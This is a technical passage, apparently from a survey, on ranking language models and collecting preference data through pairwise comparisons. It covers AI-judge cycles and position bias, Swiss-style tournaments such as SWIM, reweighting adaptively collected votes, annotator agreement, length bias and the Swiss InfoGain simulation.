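Xu and colleagues counted the prompts on which the judge's verdicts on three models were inconsistent. They treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so their main count includes cases where A beats B and B beats C but A only ties with C. They repeated the count without ties, which leaves only cycles where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

| Gaps between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, all inconsistencies | GPT-4-Turbo, real cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all inconsistencies | GPT-3.5-Turbo, real cycles |
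|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Large, then small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Small, then large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Both small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, inconsistencies were about twice as common among three close models as among three clearly different ones, and real cycles occurred on 23 prompts rather than 2. The same pattern appeared across all groups of three from the 20 models. Swiss pairing therefore spends its later rounds comparing close models, where cycles are most common. The harm should still be modest with a similar judge, since real cycles affected fewer than 3% of prompts even among close models, compared with 25% for a judge choosing at random.

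GPT-3.5-Turbo produced few real cycles, but it was not a good judge. On more than 96% of prompts, the order of the answers affected at least one of its three verdicts. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, remained after averaging over both orders. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't prove that the verdicts are accurate.

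Most of GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies also involved position bias. For the three close models, it gave the same verdicts in both orders on 217 prompts, and only one of those prompts had an inconsistency. The other 588 prompts had 67 inconsistencies. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict reduced position bias but raised total inconsistencies from 68 to 153 and real cycles from 23 to 47.

GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and stronger judges may well produce fewer cycles. The effect of reasoning should be tested again, because reasoning models now often serve as judges. *PSYCHEPASS* (Chen, Wan et al., 2026) used one of them, DeepSeek-R1, to compare 12 models in the role of a counsellor, and still found a strong position bias. DeepSeek-R1 chose the session shown first in 56.8% of comparisons and the second in 37.5%. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders, so differences in quality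 cannot explain the gap.

Swapping the order gives both models the same advantage but doesn't remove the bias from the individual verdicts. If the judge picks the first session both times, the two verdicts cancel out and the comparison doesn't help rank the models. Chen and colleagues therefore cut the sessions into stages and alternated which model's stage came first. The split then became 47.4% to 46.0%.

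### Why whole models rarely form cycles

Averaging over prompts removes most cycles because they affect only a small share of the comparisons. Suppose model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, but on 3% of prompts the preferences form a cycle in which C beats A. The overall results form this cycle only if C beats A on more than half of all prompts, which means A must win less than about 51.5% of the other prompts against C. Cycles on different prompts can also run in opposite directions and partly cancel out.

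Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 1,140 possible groups of three models when they averaged four verdicts per prompt. When they instead used one randomly chosen verdict per prompt, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

Somewhat newer judges gave similar results. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to compare jokes that nine models wrote for two sets of prompts, one of 300 and one of 400. Neither judge produced a cycle in the models' overall results on either set.

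Averaging over prompts can also create cycles. If models rank differently on coding, writing and mathematics prompts, the overall results can form a cycle even when the results on each prompt do not, just as majority votes can when people disagree. Those who run a leaderboard with very different kinds of prompts should therefore check for cycles even if the judge is consistent.

Even without cycles, the gaps in strength may not add up as the Bradley-Terry model requires. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, its own answers tied with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. If the gaps added up, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%, a difference of about 33 Elo points. With 805 prompts, chance could explain a difference of that size in a single group of three models.

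The choice of baseline affected the rankings. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline and ranked the models by their win rates against it. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average 61% had the same place in any two rankings. Some of these changes are due to chance, because small errors can swap models of nearly equal strength.

### SWIM: placing one model at a time

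Comparing all the models with each other avoids the choice of a baseline, but it takes 190 matches for 20 models. To reduce the number, Xu and colleagues propose Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking (SWIM). It works as follows:

1. Put one randomly chosen model in the ranking.
2. Pick a new model at random and compare it on all prompts with a random model from the ranking.
3. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the results so far.
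4. Compare the new model with the one closest to it in estimated strength that it has not yet met, then fit the strengths again.
5. Repeat step 4 until the new model has had about log₂ s matches, where s is the number of models already in the ranking. Then add it to the ranking and return to step 2.

SWIM takes 65 matches to rank 20 models, and the last model to enter meets only 5 of the other 19. At four judge calls per prompt, each match takes 3,220 calls, so SWIM uses about 400,000 fewer calls than a round-robin of all 190 pairs.

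SWIM works somewhat like binary search, which finds a place in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, but SWIM moves to whichever opponent the current estimate puts closest. Despite its name, it is not a Swiss tournament, because it has no rounds in which everyone plays, and models play different numbers of matches.

Xu and colleagues compared the rankings from SWIM and the round robin with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. They drew random subsets of the 20 models, with 2,000 trials for each subset size. The two methods agreed with the human ranking almost equally well, and both did better than the usual AlpacaEval method, which uses a single baseline.

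This shows that about a third of the matches can be enough, but not that pairing close opponents is the reason. A match on 805 prompts measures the gap between two fairly even models with a standard error of only about 12 Elo points. Random pairing might therefore have done nearly as well, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it.

Correcting the judge's preference for long answers improved agreement with Chatbot Arena more than switching to a round robin did. The usual AlpacaEval ranking ordered 35 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Chatbot Arena, and the round robin ordered 30 differently. After the length correction, these numbers fell to 17 and 13.

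### Swiss tournaments in 2026

Three projects from 2026 used real Swiss rounds with AI judges:

| | PsychePass | HumorRank | SABER-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items ranked | 12 models | 9 models | 150 mathematics problems per query |
| Swiss rounds | 4 | 2 or 3 | 20 |
| Comparisons relative to a round robin | 36% | 22% or 33% | 13% |
| Judge | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-OSS-120B |

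All three paired items by their results so far, then calculated the final strengths with one Bradley-Terry fit to all the comparisons.

*SABER-Math* is the closest of the three to preference data for a reward model, since it ranks single texts and can't average over prompts. Twenty comparisons per problem leave a standard error of at least 78 Elo points. Swiss pairing may also have stretched the scale of the estimated strengths, as it did in Hamilton and Tawn's simulations. SABER-Math rescales the strengths for each query to run from 0 to 5, which corrects this only if the stretch is uniform.

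Chen and colleagues compared their Swiss tournament with a round robin for six of the models. Each model had 600 comparisons in the Swiss version and 1,000 in the round robin, and the final ratings did not differ significantly. This is an easy test, because three rounds are enough to pair each model with three of its five possible opponents.

Two experienced counsellors also judged 30 cases, each on four aspects of counselling. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.96 between the AI judge and each counsellor when a strong model met a weak one. It fell to about 0.57 when two strong models met, although it was still 0.85 between the two counsellors. The AI judge was therefore least reliable in the matches that a Swiss tournament favours, and it missed differences that the counsellors could see. These figures are rough because there were so few cases.

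No pairing rule corrects a judge's fixed preferences. Ajayi and Mitra rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges because each chose its own jokes in 87.5% of comparisons in a five-prompt trial. This is weak evidence of bias for GPT-5, since its jokes also won 84% of comparisons when Llama was the judge. Bias is more plausible for Gemini, whose jokes won only 63% under Llama.

### A ranking that depends on who met whom

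HumorRank is a better test of Swiss pairing because it also includes a full round robin with the same prompts and judges. With three rounds and Llama as the judge, the Swiss ranking of the nine models put three of the 36 pairs in the wrong order on each set of prompts. That gives a Kendall's tau of 0.83, although the paper reports 0.89 for the 300-prompt set. With two rounds, five pairs were in the wrong order and tau was 0.72. The strongest model and the two weakest kept their places throughout, while the order of the models in the middle changed, as it does in chess.

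These errors are unlikely to come from having too few comparisons. In the three-round Swiss tournament on 300 prompts, each model had about 800 comparisons, yet for five of the nine models, the 95% confidence interval did not contain the model's full round-robin rating. HumorGen-7B, a small model trained to write jokes, was rated 1093 in the round robin but 1042 in the Swiss tournament, with an interval from 1013 to 1071. On the other set of prompts, six of the nine intervals did not contain the round-robin rating.

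If the Bradley-Terry model were correct, a model's rating would be about the same whichever opponents it met. The misses suggest that the gaps between these models aren't additive. Ajayi and Mitra also simulated a three-round tournament of nine models with results that followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Tau was 0.94, but the simulated models were evenly spaced, which makes them easier to rank.

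Ranking the models by their share of wins would have agreed with the full round robin at least as well as the Bradley-Terry fit in all six of the short tournaments for which the paper gives complete tables. The values of tau, calculated from those tables, are:

| Prompts and judge | Rounds | Bradley-Terry fit | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, Llama | 3 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 300 prompts, Llama | 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
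| 400 prompts, Llama | 3 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 400 prompts, Llama | 2 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 400 prompts, Qwen | 3 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 400 prompts, Qwen | 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The differences are only one or two pairs of models, and the six tournaments are not independent, so these results are no reason to prefer counting wins in general. But they show that a Bradley-Terry fit can't be assumed to be a safe way to score a short Swiss tournament.

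Agreement between judges is not a reliable check either. On the 400-prompt set, the two judges produced identical rankings after two rounds, but both differed from the full rankings. If two judges assess the same selection of pairs, the selection can bias both rankings in the same direction.

### Reweighting adaptively collected votes

Sites such as Arena face the same problem with human votes. They often use earlier results to choose which models to show, for example to tell similarly ranked models apart, test new ones quickly or keep users happy with strong ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can change the ranking and how to correct it.

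In the earlier example of gaps that don't add up, A beats both B and C 55% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and a round robin ranks B first. Suppose a site considers the match between B and C too lopsided to be useful and gives it only 5% of the votes, with 47.5% for each of the other two pairs. The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks A first, and collecting more votes in the same proportions won't change that.

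The correction first divides each vote's weight by the probability with which the site chose that pair. A vote between B and C then counts 20 times and any other vote about 2.1 times. With 1,000 votes, each pair has a total weight of about 1,000, as in a balanced round robin, and B comes first again. However, a third of the total weight now comes from about 50 votes, which measure B's win rate against C with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points.

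Sargent and colleagues reduce this error with an AI judge that predicts how people would vote. Suppose it predicts that users would prefer B to C on 90% of 10,000 prompts without votes. On the 50 prompts that do have votes, it predicts 88%, but users chose B on only 78%. The judge is therefore 10 points too favourable to B, and the corrected estimate is 80%. In general, for one pair of models,

win rate = λ × (average prediction on prompts without votes) + average of (vote − λ × prediction) on prompts with votes,

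where the second average uses the weights described above. The method chooses λ for each pair from the data. A useless judge gets a λ near 0, which leaves only the human votes, and a perfect one gets a λ near 1. For Bradley-Terry strengths, the same correction goes into the equations that determine the fit. In large samples, adding the judge can't make the strengths less precise overall.

As an example of an imprecise ranking, Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the votes were consistent with the top model placing anywhere from 1st to 29th. In their own synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

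A pure Swiss tournament can't use this correction because, once the scores are known, the pairing rule gives many pairs a probability of zero, and weighting can't replace missing votes. Sargent and colleagues prove that, as long as human votes are noisy, an AI judge can't fully replace them for a pair that the site almost never shows. Every pair therefore needs a minimum probability of being shown. With nine models there are 36 pairs, so a minimum of 1% each leaves 64% of the votes to be assigned by the Swiss rule or another pairing rule.

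The theory also assumes that there are many votes and that selection probabilities stabilize over time. These assumptions are realistic for a public leaderboard but not for a three-round tournament of eight answers.

### Choosing prompts as well as pairs

When ranking whole models, the organiser can choose the prompts as well as the pairs, whereas Swiss pairing chooses only the pairs. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses both. A sorting algorithm decides which two models to compare, and people vote on the models' answers until one model is clearly better.

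The stopping rule works like a bet. To test whether B is better than A, the method starts with a stake of 1, increases it after each vote for B and reduces it after each vote for A. A second stake does the reverse to test whether A is better. If B is worse, the first stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method can stop at that point and rank B above A. If the bets are sized for a model that wins 75% of votes, each vote for B multiplies the first stake by 1.5 and each vote for A multiplies it by 0.5, so eight votes in a row for B are enough to stop.

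On average, a model that wins 75% of votes needs about 23 votes to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 against an even split, and one that wins 55% needs about 600. A Swiss tournament gives both matches the same number of votes, so it either wastes votes on the first match or leaves the second unsettled.

To reduce the number of votes further, an AI model predicts which prompts will probably produce a clear preference, and the method shows those more often. It then reweights the votes so that they still measure performance on the original mix of prompts. Poor predictions make the test slower but don't raise its error rate. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the whole method ranked models accurately with about 7 to 22% of the full number of evaluations.

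## Human annotators comparing model outputs

A match between two language models averages over hundreds of prompts, so a few wrong verdicts hardly affect the ranking. In a preference dataset, each answer may appear in only a few comparisons, often with one verdict each. Swiss pairing's performance with such data depends on how often annotators agree about single answers, and on why they disagree.

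Human comparisons became a standard part of training with InstructGPT in 2022. A year later, Meta also recorded how strong each preference was for Llama 2, and graded scales are now common. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes a five-point scale that runs from the first output being "much better" to the second being "much better", with a tie in the middle. Using the full scale instead of plain wins and losses did not change how the models ranked, but it made annotators more confident in their ratings.

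### How often annotators agree

Recent studies report very different rates of agreement, partly because some let annotators call a tie. *TaP* (2025), a method for generating preference data, includes a check of 300 pairs of answers, each pair from two models. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence, three annotators chose among four labels for each pair. Annotators in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) compared research ideas and could call a tie.

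| Study | What annotators compared | How often two annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* | Answers from two models | Almost 80% |
| *SocialArena* | Pairs of responses, four labels | 57% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Research ideas, ties allowed | 44% |

The figure for SocialArena follows from all three annotators agreeing on 39% of the samples and exactly two agreeing on 53%. Random labels would have given a figure of 25%. The 44% agreement on research ideas is less worrying than it looks, because the annotators preferred opposite ideas only 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one called a tie and the other did not.

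Filtering can make agreement look much higher than it was. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, weighted to count large disagreements more heavily. The compilers calculated it after removing outlying votes and the most disputed pairs. For an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2, they report 0.88 after similar filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.39 using all of that dataset's annotations. The two HelpSteer2 figures are not strictly comparable, because one uses direct preferences and the other uses differences between helpfulness scores. But filtering alone can have a large effect. If five people vote on a two-way question, at least three always agree, so keeping only the three most similar votes would produce unanimous agreement even if everyone voted at random.

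### Agreement on close pairs

If the better answer wins each vote with probability p, two independent annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry model, this probability is 50% for answers with equal scores, 61% when the scores differ by 1, 79% when they differ by 2 and 91% when they differ by 3.

The evidence from real annotators agrees with this but is limited. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons, they preferred the same output in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first rated one output much better, compared with 59% of the pairs where they had rated one slightly better. Switching to a tie counted as inconsistent. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference.

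The researchers responded by dropping the slight preferences and training only on 291 clear ones. Swiss pairing instead selects the pairs that are hardest to judge. Slight preferences still contain information, though. If the repeats were independent, 59% agreement means that a typical slightly better answer wins about 71% of the time. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose close pairs for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Experts compared only the two best research reports on each question, because a pair with an obvious winner teaches a model less about fine distinctions.

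*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports a larger study, but its evidence is weaker than it seems because the dataset's filter guarantees one of the two results. The study took HelpSteer3 pairs on which all annotators but one preferred the same response, then checked whether the remaining annotator did too. That vote matched the others 96% of the time when their preferences were weak and 100% of the time when they were stronger. The filter guarantees the 100%. Annotators voted on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero, and the dataset's compilers excluded any pair whose retained votes differed by more than 2. If one annotator chose 2 or 3, a vote for the other response would be at least 3 points away, so the pair would have been excluded.

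Disagreement also shows how much a team could gain from better pairing. Two annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the Fisher information of one comparison. In *TaP*, annotators disagreed about slightly more than 20% of pairs, so each comparison provided about 0.10 units of information on average, out of a possible 0.25. Perfectly matched pairs would have provided about 150% more information. With 30% disagreement, better pairing could add at most 67%. These limits apply only if all disagreement comes from pairs being close, but annotators disagree for other reasons too.

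### Random slips

Annotators sometimes misread an answer, lose concentration or click the wrong button, on obvious pairs as well as close ones. Researchers try to remove careless work beforehand. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other abnormal behaviour.

The repeated comparisons in that study give a rough upper estimate of the rate of remaining slips. If every reversal of a clear preference were due to a slip, each vote would have a 15% chance of being wrong. The true rate is probably lower, because people also change their minds.

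As in the simulated listening tests, a flip rate of f changes a win probability of p to f + (1 − 2f)p. Near an even match, the win probability rises with a slope of 0.25 per unit of strength without flips. With 15% flips, the slope falls to 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, while the variance of the result stays at 0.25. The Fisher information is therefore 0.175² / 0.25 = 0.12, about half its value without flips. At a gap of 2, the slope falls from 0.105 to 0.0735 and the variance rises from 0.105 to 0.179, so the Fisher information is 0.030.

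| Flip rate | Information, equal pair | Information, gap of 2 | Extra comparisons needed, equal pair | Extra comparisons needed, gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.250 | 0.105 | – | – |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.030 | 2 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.013 | 4 times as many | 8 times as many |

Annotators' mistakes make comparisons much less informative, but close pairs are still worth favoring. When 15% of labels are flipped, a pair of equally good outputs is 4 times as informative as a pair with a quality gap of 2.

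Annotator errors make a short tournament less reliable at finding closely matched pairs. If annotators pick the worse answer in 15% of comparisons, an answer that every careful reader would call the best of eight wins all three of its comparisons only 61% of the time. After a loss, it meets weaker opponents, so some of the remaining comparisons are more lopsided than they should be.

A team can measure its annotators' flip rate by including pairs with an obvious winner. If two annotators agree on 96% of these pairs, each picks the wrong output about 2% of the time. This check takes little extra work, and without it a team can't tell whether disagreements come from careless annotators or difficult pairs.

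### Biases that annotators share

Averaging many votes removes slips because they go in both directions. It does not remove an error that most annotators make, such as taking a longer answer for a more accurate one. Suppose a shared bias adds b to the apparent strength of the longer answer. Its chance of winning is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(gap + b)),

where the gap is negative if the longer answer is worse. Whenever its deficit is smaller than b, the worse answer wins most votes.

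For example, if b is 0.5, a longer answer that is worse by 0.3 wins 55% of votes. Adding votes only makes this wrong result look more certain, since a majority of three annotators picks the longer answer 57% of the time, a majority of 101 picks it 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always does. If the longer answer is worse by 2, the bias raises its share of votes from 12% to 18%, and the better answer still wins easily.

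The bias is therefore most likely to reverse the majority when two answers are close in quality. This example again assumes that b is 0.5, that the two answers always differ in length, and that length is unrelated to quality. If the answers' strengths have a standard deviation of 1, the bias reverses the majority in about 14% of randomly chosen pairs. If a pairing rule reduces the standard deviation of the gaps in strength between paired answers to 0.5, the bias reverses the majority in about 34% of pairs. A single reversal does little harm because the two answers are similar in quality, but every reversal favors the longer answer, so together they move long answers up the ranking.

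High reliability does not rule out a shared bias. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and compared the preferences in each. The split-half reliability was about 0.97, which shows that the averages are reproducible, but any bias common to both halves would be reproduced as well.

Position bias is the easiest bias to handle because a team can randomize the order of the answers. The bias then helps each answer half the time and acts almost like a small amount of random noise. With a true gap of 0.3 and a position bias of 0.5, the better answer's share of votes falls only from 57.4% to 57.0%.

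Human position bias also seems to be small. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The average for programming questions was −0.128, which is too far from zero to be chance with 8,857 pairs. The paper suggests that annotators may have favoured one position, or that better models may have appeared there more often.

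Randomizing the order of the answers does not remove bias from length or style, because these are properties of the answers themselves. A team can compare answers of similar length, or estimate the effect of length separately when fitting the answers' strengths. If it does neither, the reward model learns the bias. Under the formula above, the best-fitting reward adds b to every longer answer, whether the training pairs were closely matched or chosen at random.

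Reward models can favor style over correctness. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested many of them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. The team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 89% of the time on the easy version and 42% on the hard one, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A score below 50% means style usually outweighed correctness. These models learned partly from AI labels, so human annotators are not necessarily the source of the bias.

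### Real differences in what people want

Careful annotators can disagree about which answer is better because they want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for such cases in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 answer pairs, each judged by four annotators. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

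The researchers then read 100 diverging examples from each dataset and recorded the likely causes, often several for one pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotator mistakes. This is convincing for strong disagreements: in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, different annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, which would be hard to explain if the answers were nearly equal. But the researchers left out pairs that every annotator rated as a slight preference or a tie, and difficulty should matter most for those pairs. Their result therefore does not show what share of all disagreement is due to taste.

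Preferring longer answers can be a matter of taste, as here, or a bias, as above. An annotator may choose the longer answer because they want more detail, which is reasonable, or because they wrongly assume that a longer answer must have fewer errors, and the vote looks the same either way.

The Bradley-Terry model also doesn't distinguish divided opinion from a difficult choice. If 60% of people always want the short answer and 40% always want the long one, the votes look the same as those for two answers whose scores differ by 0.4. A Swiss tournament will treat the pair as close and keep comparing both answers with others of similar score, even though every annotator finds the choice easy.

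Reward models' scores can fail to reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some models on majority labels and others on every individual vote. Both kinds often scored one answer clearly higher even when annotators were divided, much as they did when annotators agreed.

A team can separate taste from difficulty by asking the same people to judge some pairs again. If each person repeats their choice but people disagree with one another, the cause is taste or another stable difference between them. If people also contradict themselves, the pair is difficult or they are careless. Comparing self-agreement in one study with agreement between people in another doesn't work. The participants who judged answers to their own questions agreed with themselves 68% of the time, less than different annotators agreed with one another in *TaP*.

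Real differences in preference can also stay hidden because the answers are too similar. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose a favourite from four answers to each, three of which were written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences.

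On average, 15% of sets of four answers sampled from a model in the usual way included at least one that reflected traditional values. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. A pairing rule can only pair answers the model has produced, so with the usual sampling, most annotators would never get to express a preference for traditional values.

### Cycles in majority preferences

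As the first section mentioned, differences in taste can produce a cycle even if no annotator contradicts themselves. This happens, for example, if answer A is the most accurate, B the shortest and C the friendliest:

| What the annotator values most | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, B, C |
| Brevity | B, C, A |
| Friendliness | C, A, B |

When three annotators compare answers, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each by two votes to one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that a model should sometimes choose among answers at random. If the model always gave the same answer, two of the three annotators would prefer a different one.

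The pairs that annotators see affect what a reward model learns from this cycle. If they judge all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives every answer the same score. If nobody compares A with C, the fit scores A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although two of the three prefer C. Swiss pairing can create this error because it leaves out many pairs, but random pairing with few comparisons can too.

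In theory, cycles could be common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if people's rankings are random, the chance of a majority cycle among three answers stays above a fixed level, however many people vote. It also shows that cycles become more likely as the number of answers grows. With three annotators and three answers, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. Eight answers contain 56 groups of three, so on average about three of them would form a cycle.

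Real annotators agree more than they would if they ranked outputs at random. If each of three annotators has a 50% chance of holding a common ranking of three outputs and otherwise ranks them at random, the chance that their majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) falls from 5.6% to 2.8%.

Nobody seems to have measured how common majority cycles are in human preference data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The large datasets are poorly suited to finding them:

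- Khorasani and colleagues examined 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 and found a closed loop of comparisons for only one. For most prompts, annotators had compared a single pair.
- Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human preferences and tested only AI judges for cycles. Many of the human preferences come from the scores of comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange. The comment with the higher score counts as preferred, so a cycle is impossible.
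- In the dataset of Zhang, Milli and colleagues, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. But they picked a favourite from four answers, which does not show how they would rank the other three.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) had to construct the preference cycles it used to train a model. It took answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and used a different quality to choose the preferred answer in each pair. This tests whether a model can learn a cycle, but does not measure how often people produce one.

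Swiss tournaments could help fill this gap, because they compare several answers to the same prompt. In the eight-item example from the first section, F, G and H all met one another. With one vote per pair, a cycle among them could easily arise by chance, so a team would need to collect several votes on each pair or compare the rate of cycles with the rate expected by chance.

### A second opinion or a new pair

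A team can spend its budget on more votes for the same pairs or on new pairs. Suppose careful annotators would all give the same verdict on a pair, but mistakes reverse 25% of the recorded verdicts. The majority of three votes is then right 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25).

Taking the majority of three votes reduces the flip rate from 25% to 16%, which makes an evenly matched pair 1.9 times as informative and a pair with a gap of 2 about 2.2 times as informative. Using the three votes on three new pairs instead provides 3 times as much information as one vote. Asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree lowers the average to 2.4 votes per pair, but this is still a larger increase in votes than in information. If new answers are cheap, labeling new pairs is therefore the better use of votes for training.

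Repeated votes on the same pair are more valuable when a wrong label would be especially harmful, as in a test set. A team also needs some repeated votes to measure annotators' mistakes and differences in taste. Eight answers to a prompt make only 28 different pairs, so after comparing them all, the team has to repeat pairs unless it adds answers or prompts.

If a pair has several votes, a majority label loses information because it treats two votes to one the same as three to none. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead trains on the share of votes, counting a tie as half a vote for each side, and discards pairs with an even split. Swiss pairing tends to produce such pairs, so discarding them would waste evidence that the two answers deserve similar scores.

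Extra votes or pairs do not correct a shared error, and one large experiment suggests how much that can matter. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources. People carefully checked a small part, AI judges relabelled other pairs using similar human-checked examples, and reward models helped filter the rest.

The researchers tested this process on an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial, carefully chosen data did not improve the model. Adding curated pairs kept improving the results, and about 290,000 of them were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Also training on the pairs whose labels the checkers had rejected, with those labels reversed, helped further.

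Random slips probably don't explain why the uncurated data failed to help. Even with 25% of labels flipped, 12 million evenly matched pairs contain as much information as 3 million clean ones, which should have helped. Shared errors are a more likely explanation, because more data repeats them. But the result is only weak evidence about human annotators, since the researchers had moved all the originally human-labelled pairs into an earlier stage. Curation also changed which pairs the model was trained on, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement.

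A smaller experiment tested human work directly. The same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set:

| Help for annotators | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new data (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and answers only | 71.4 |
| AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
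| Full checking procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is much too large to be. The same people did all the checking, so the larger gain must come mainly from the better information and tools, which let them catch false claims and broken code that another quick vote would probably have missed.

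## Swiss InfoGain: a simulation for human feedback

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tested their proposal in a simulation, without annotators or a reward model. They gave 100 items random strengths, simulated choices between them, and measured how well several methods recovered the strengths. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, and the alternatives reportedly needed about 16,000 to catch up. A saving of that size would make preference data much cheaper to collect. But the paper is inconsistent about the comparison budget and how the simulated judge chose, and the advantage is too large for a judge as noisy as the one it describes.

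### Choosing and scoring the pairs

The main methods differ in both pairing and scoring:

| Method | Pairing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Random | Bradley-Terry fit |
| Borda, random | Random | Wins, with half a point for a tie |
| Borda–Copeland | Full round robin | Wins, with half a point for a tie |
| Plain Swiss | Items with equal Elo ratings | Elo |
| Random, then Swiss | Random rounds, then closest Elo ratings | Elo |
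| Swiss InfoGain | Pairs with the highest p(1 − p) | Elo |

In the plain Swiss version, every item starts with a rating of 1000. The program groups items with exactly the same rating, shuffles each group, pairs its members and updates the ratings after the round. It stops when no two items have the same rating, which takes 450 to 550 comparisons.

The mixed version starts with random rounds to spread the ratings out. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos tried every division of the budget and found that half random and half Swiss worked best on average. A team could prepare the random half in advance.

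Swiss InfoGain works as follows:

1. Give every item the same rating and pair the items at random.
2. Update the ratings after the round.
3. For each possible pair, calculate p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one item beats the other.
4. Compare the pairs with the highest values and discard those with a predictable outcome.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no informative pairs remain.

Sorting pairs by p(1 − p) gives the same order as sorting them by rating gap, so Swiss InfoGain pairs the items with the closest ratings. Its advantage over the plain version is that it can pair items with different ratings, so the tournament can continue for longer.

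Unlike Glickman and Jensen's method for chess, the rule doesn't account for how well each item's strength is known, so it can keep comparing two items that earlier results have shown to be equal.

### The reported results

The true strengths came from a normal distribution with a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of 200. For two items D points apart, the chance of a tie was

P(tie) = (1/3) × e^(−D/200).

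Equal items tied a third of the time, and an Elo-type formula divided the remaining probability between the two possible winners. The main measure was the correlation between estimated and true strengths.

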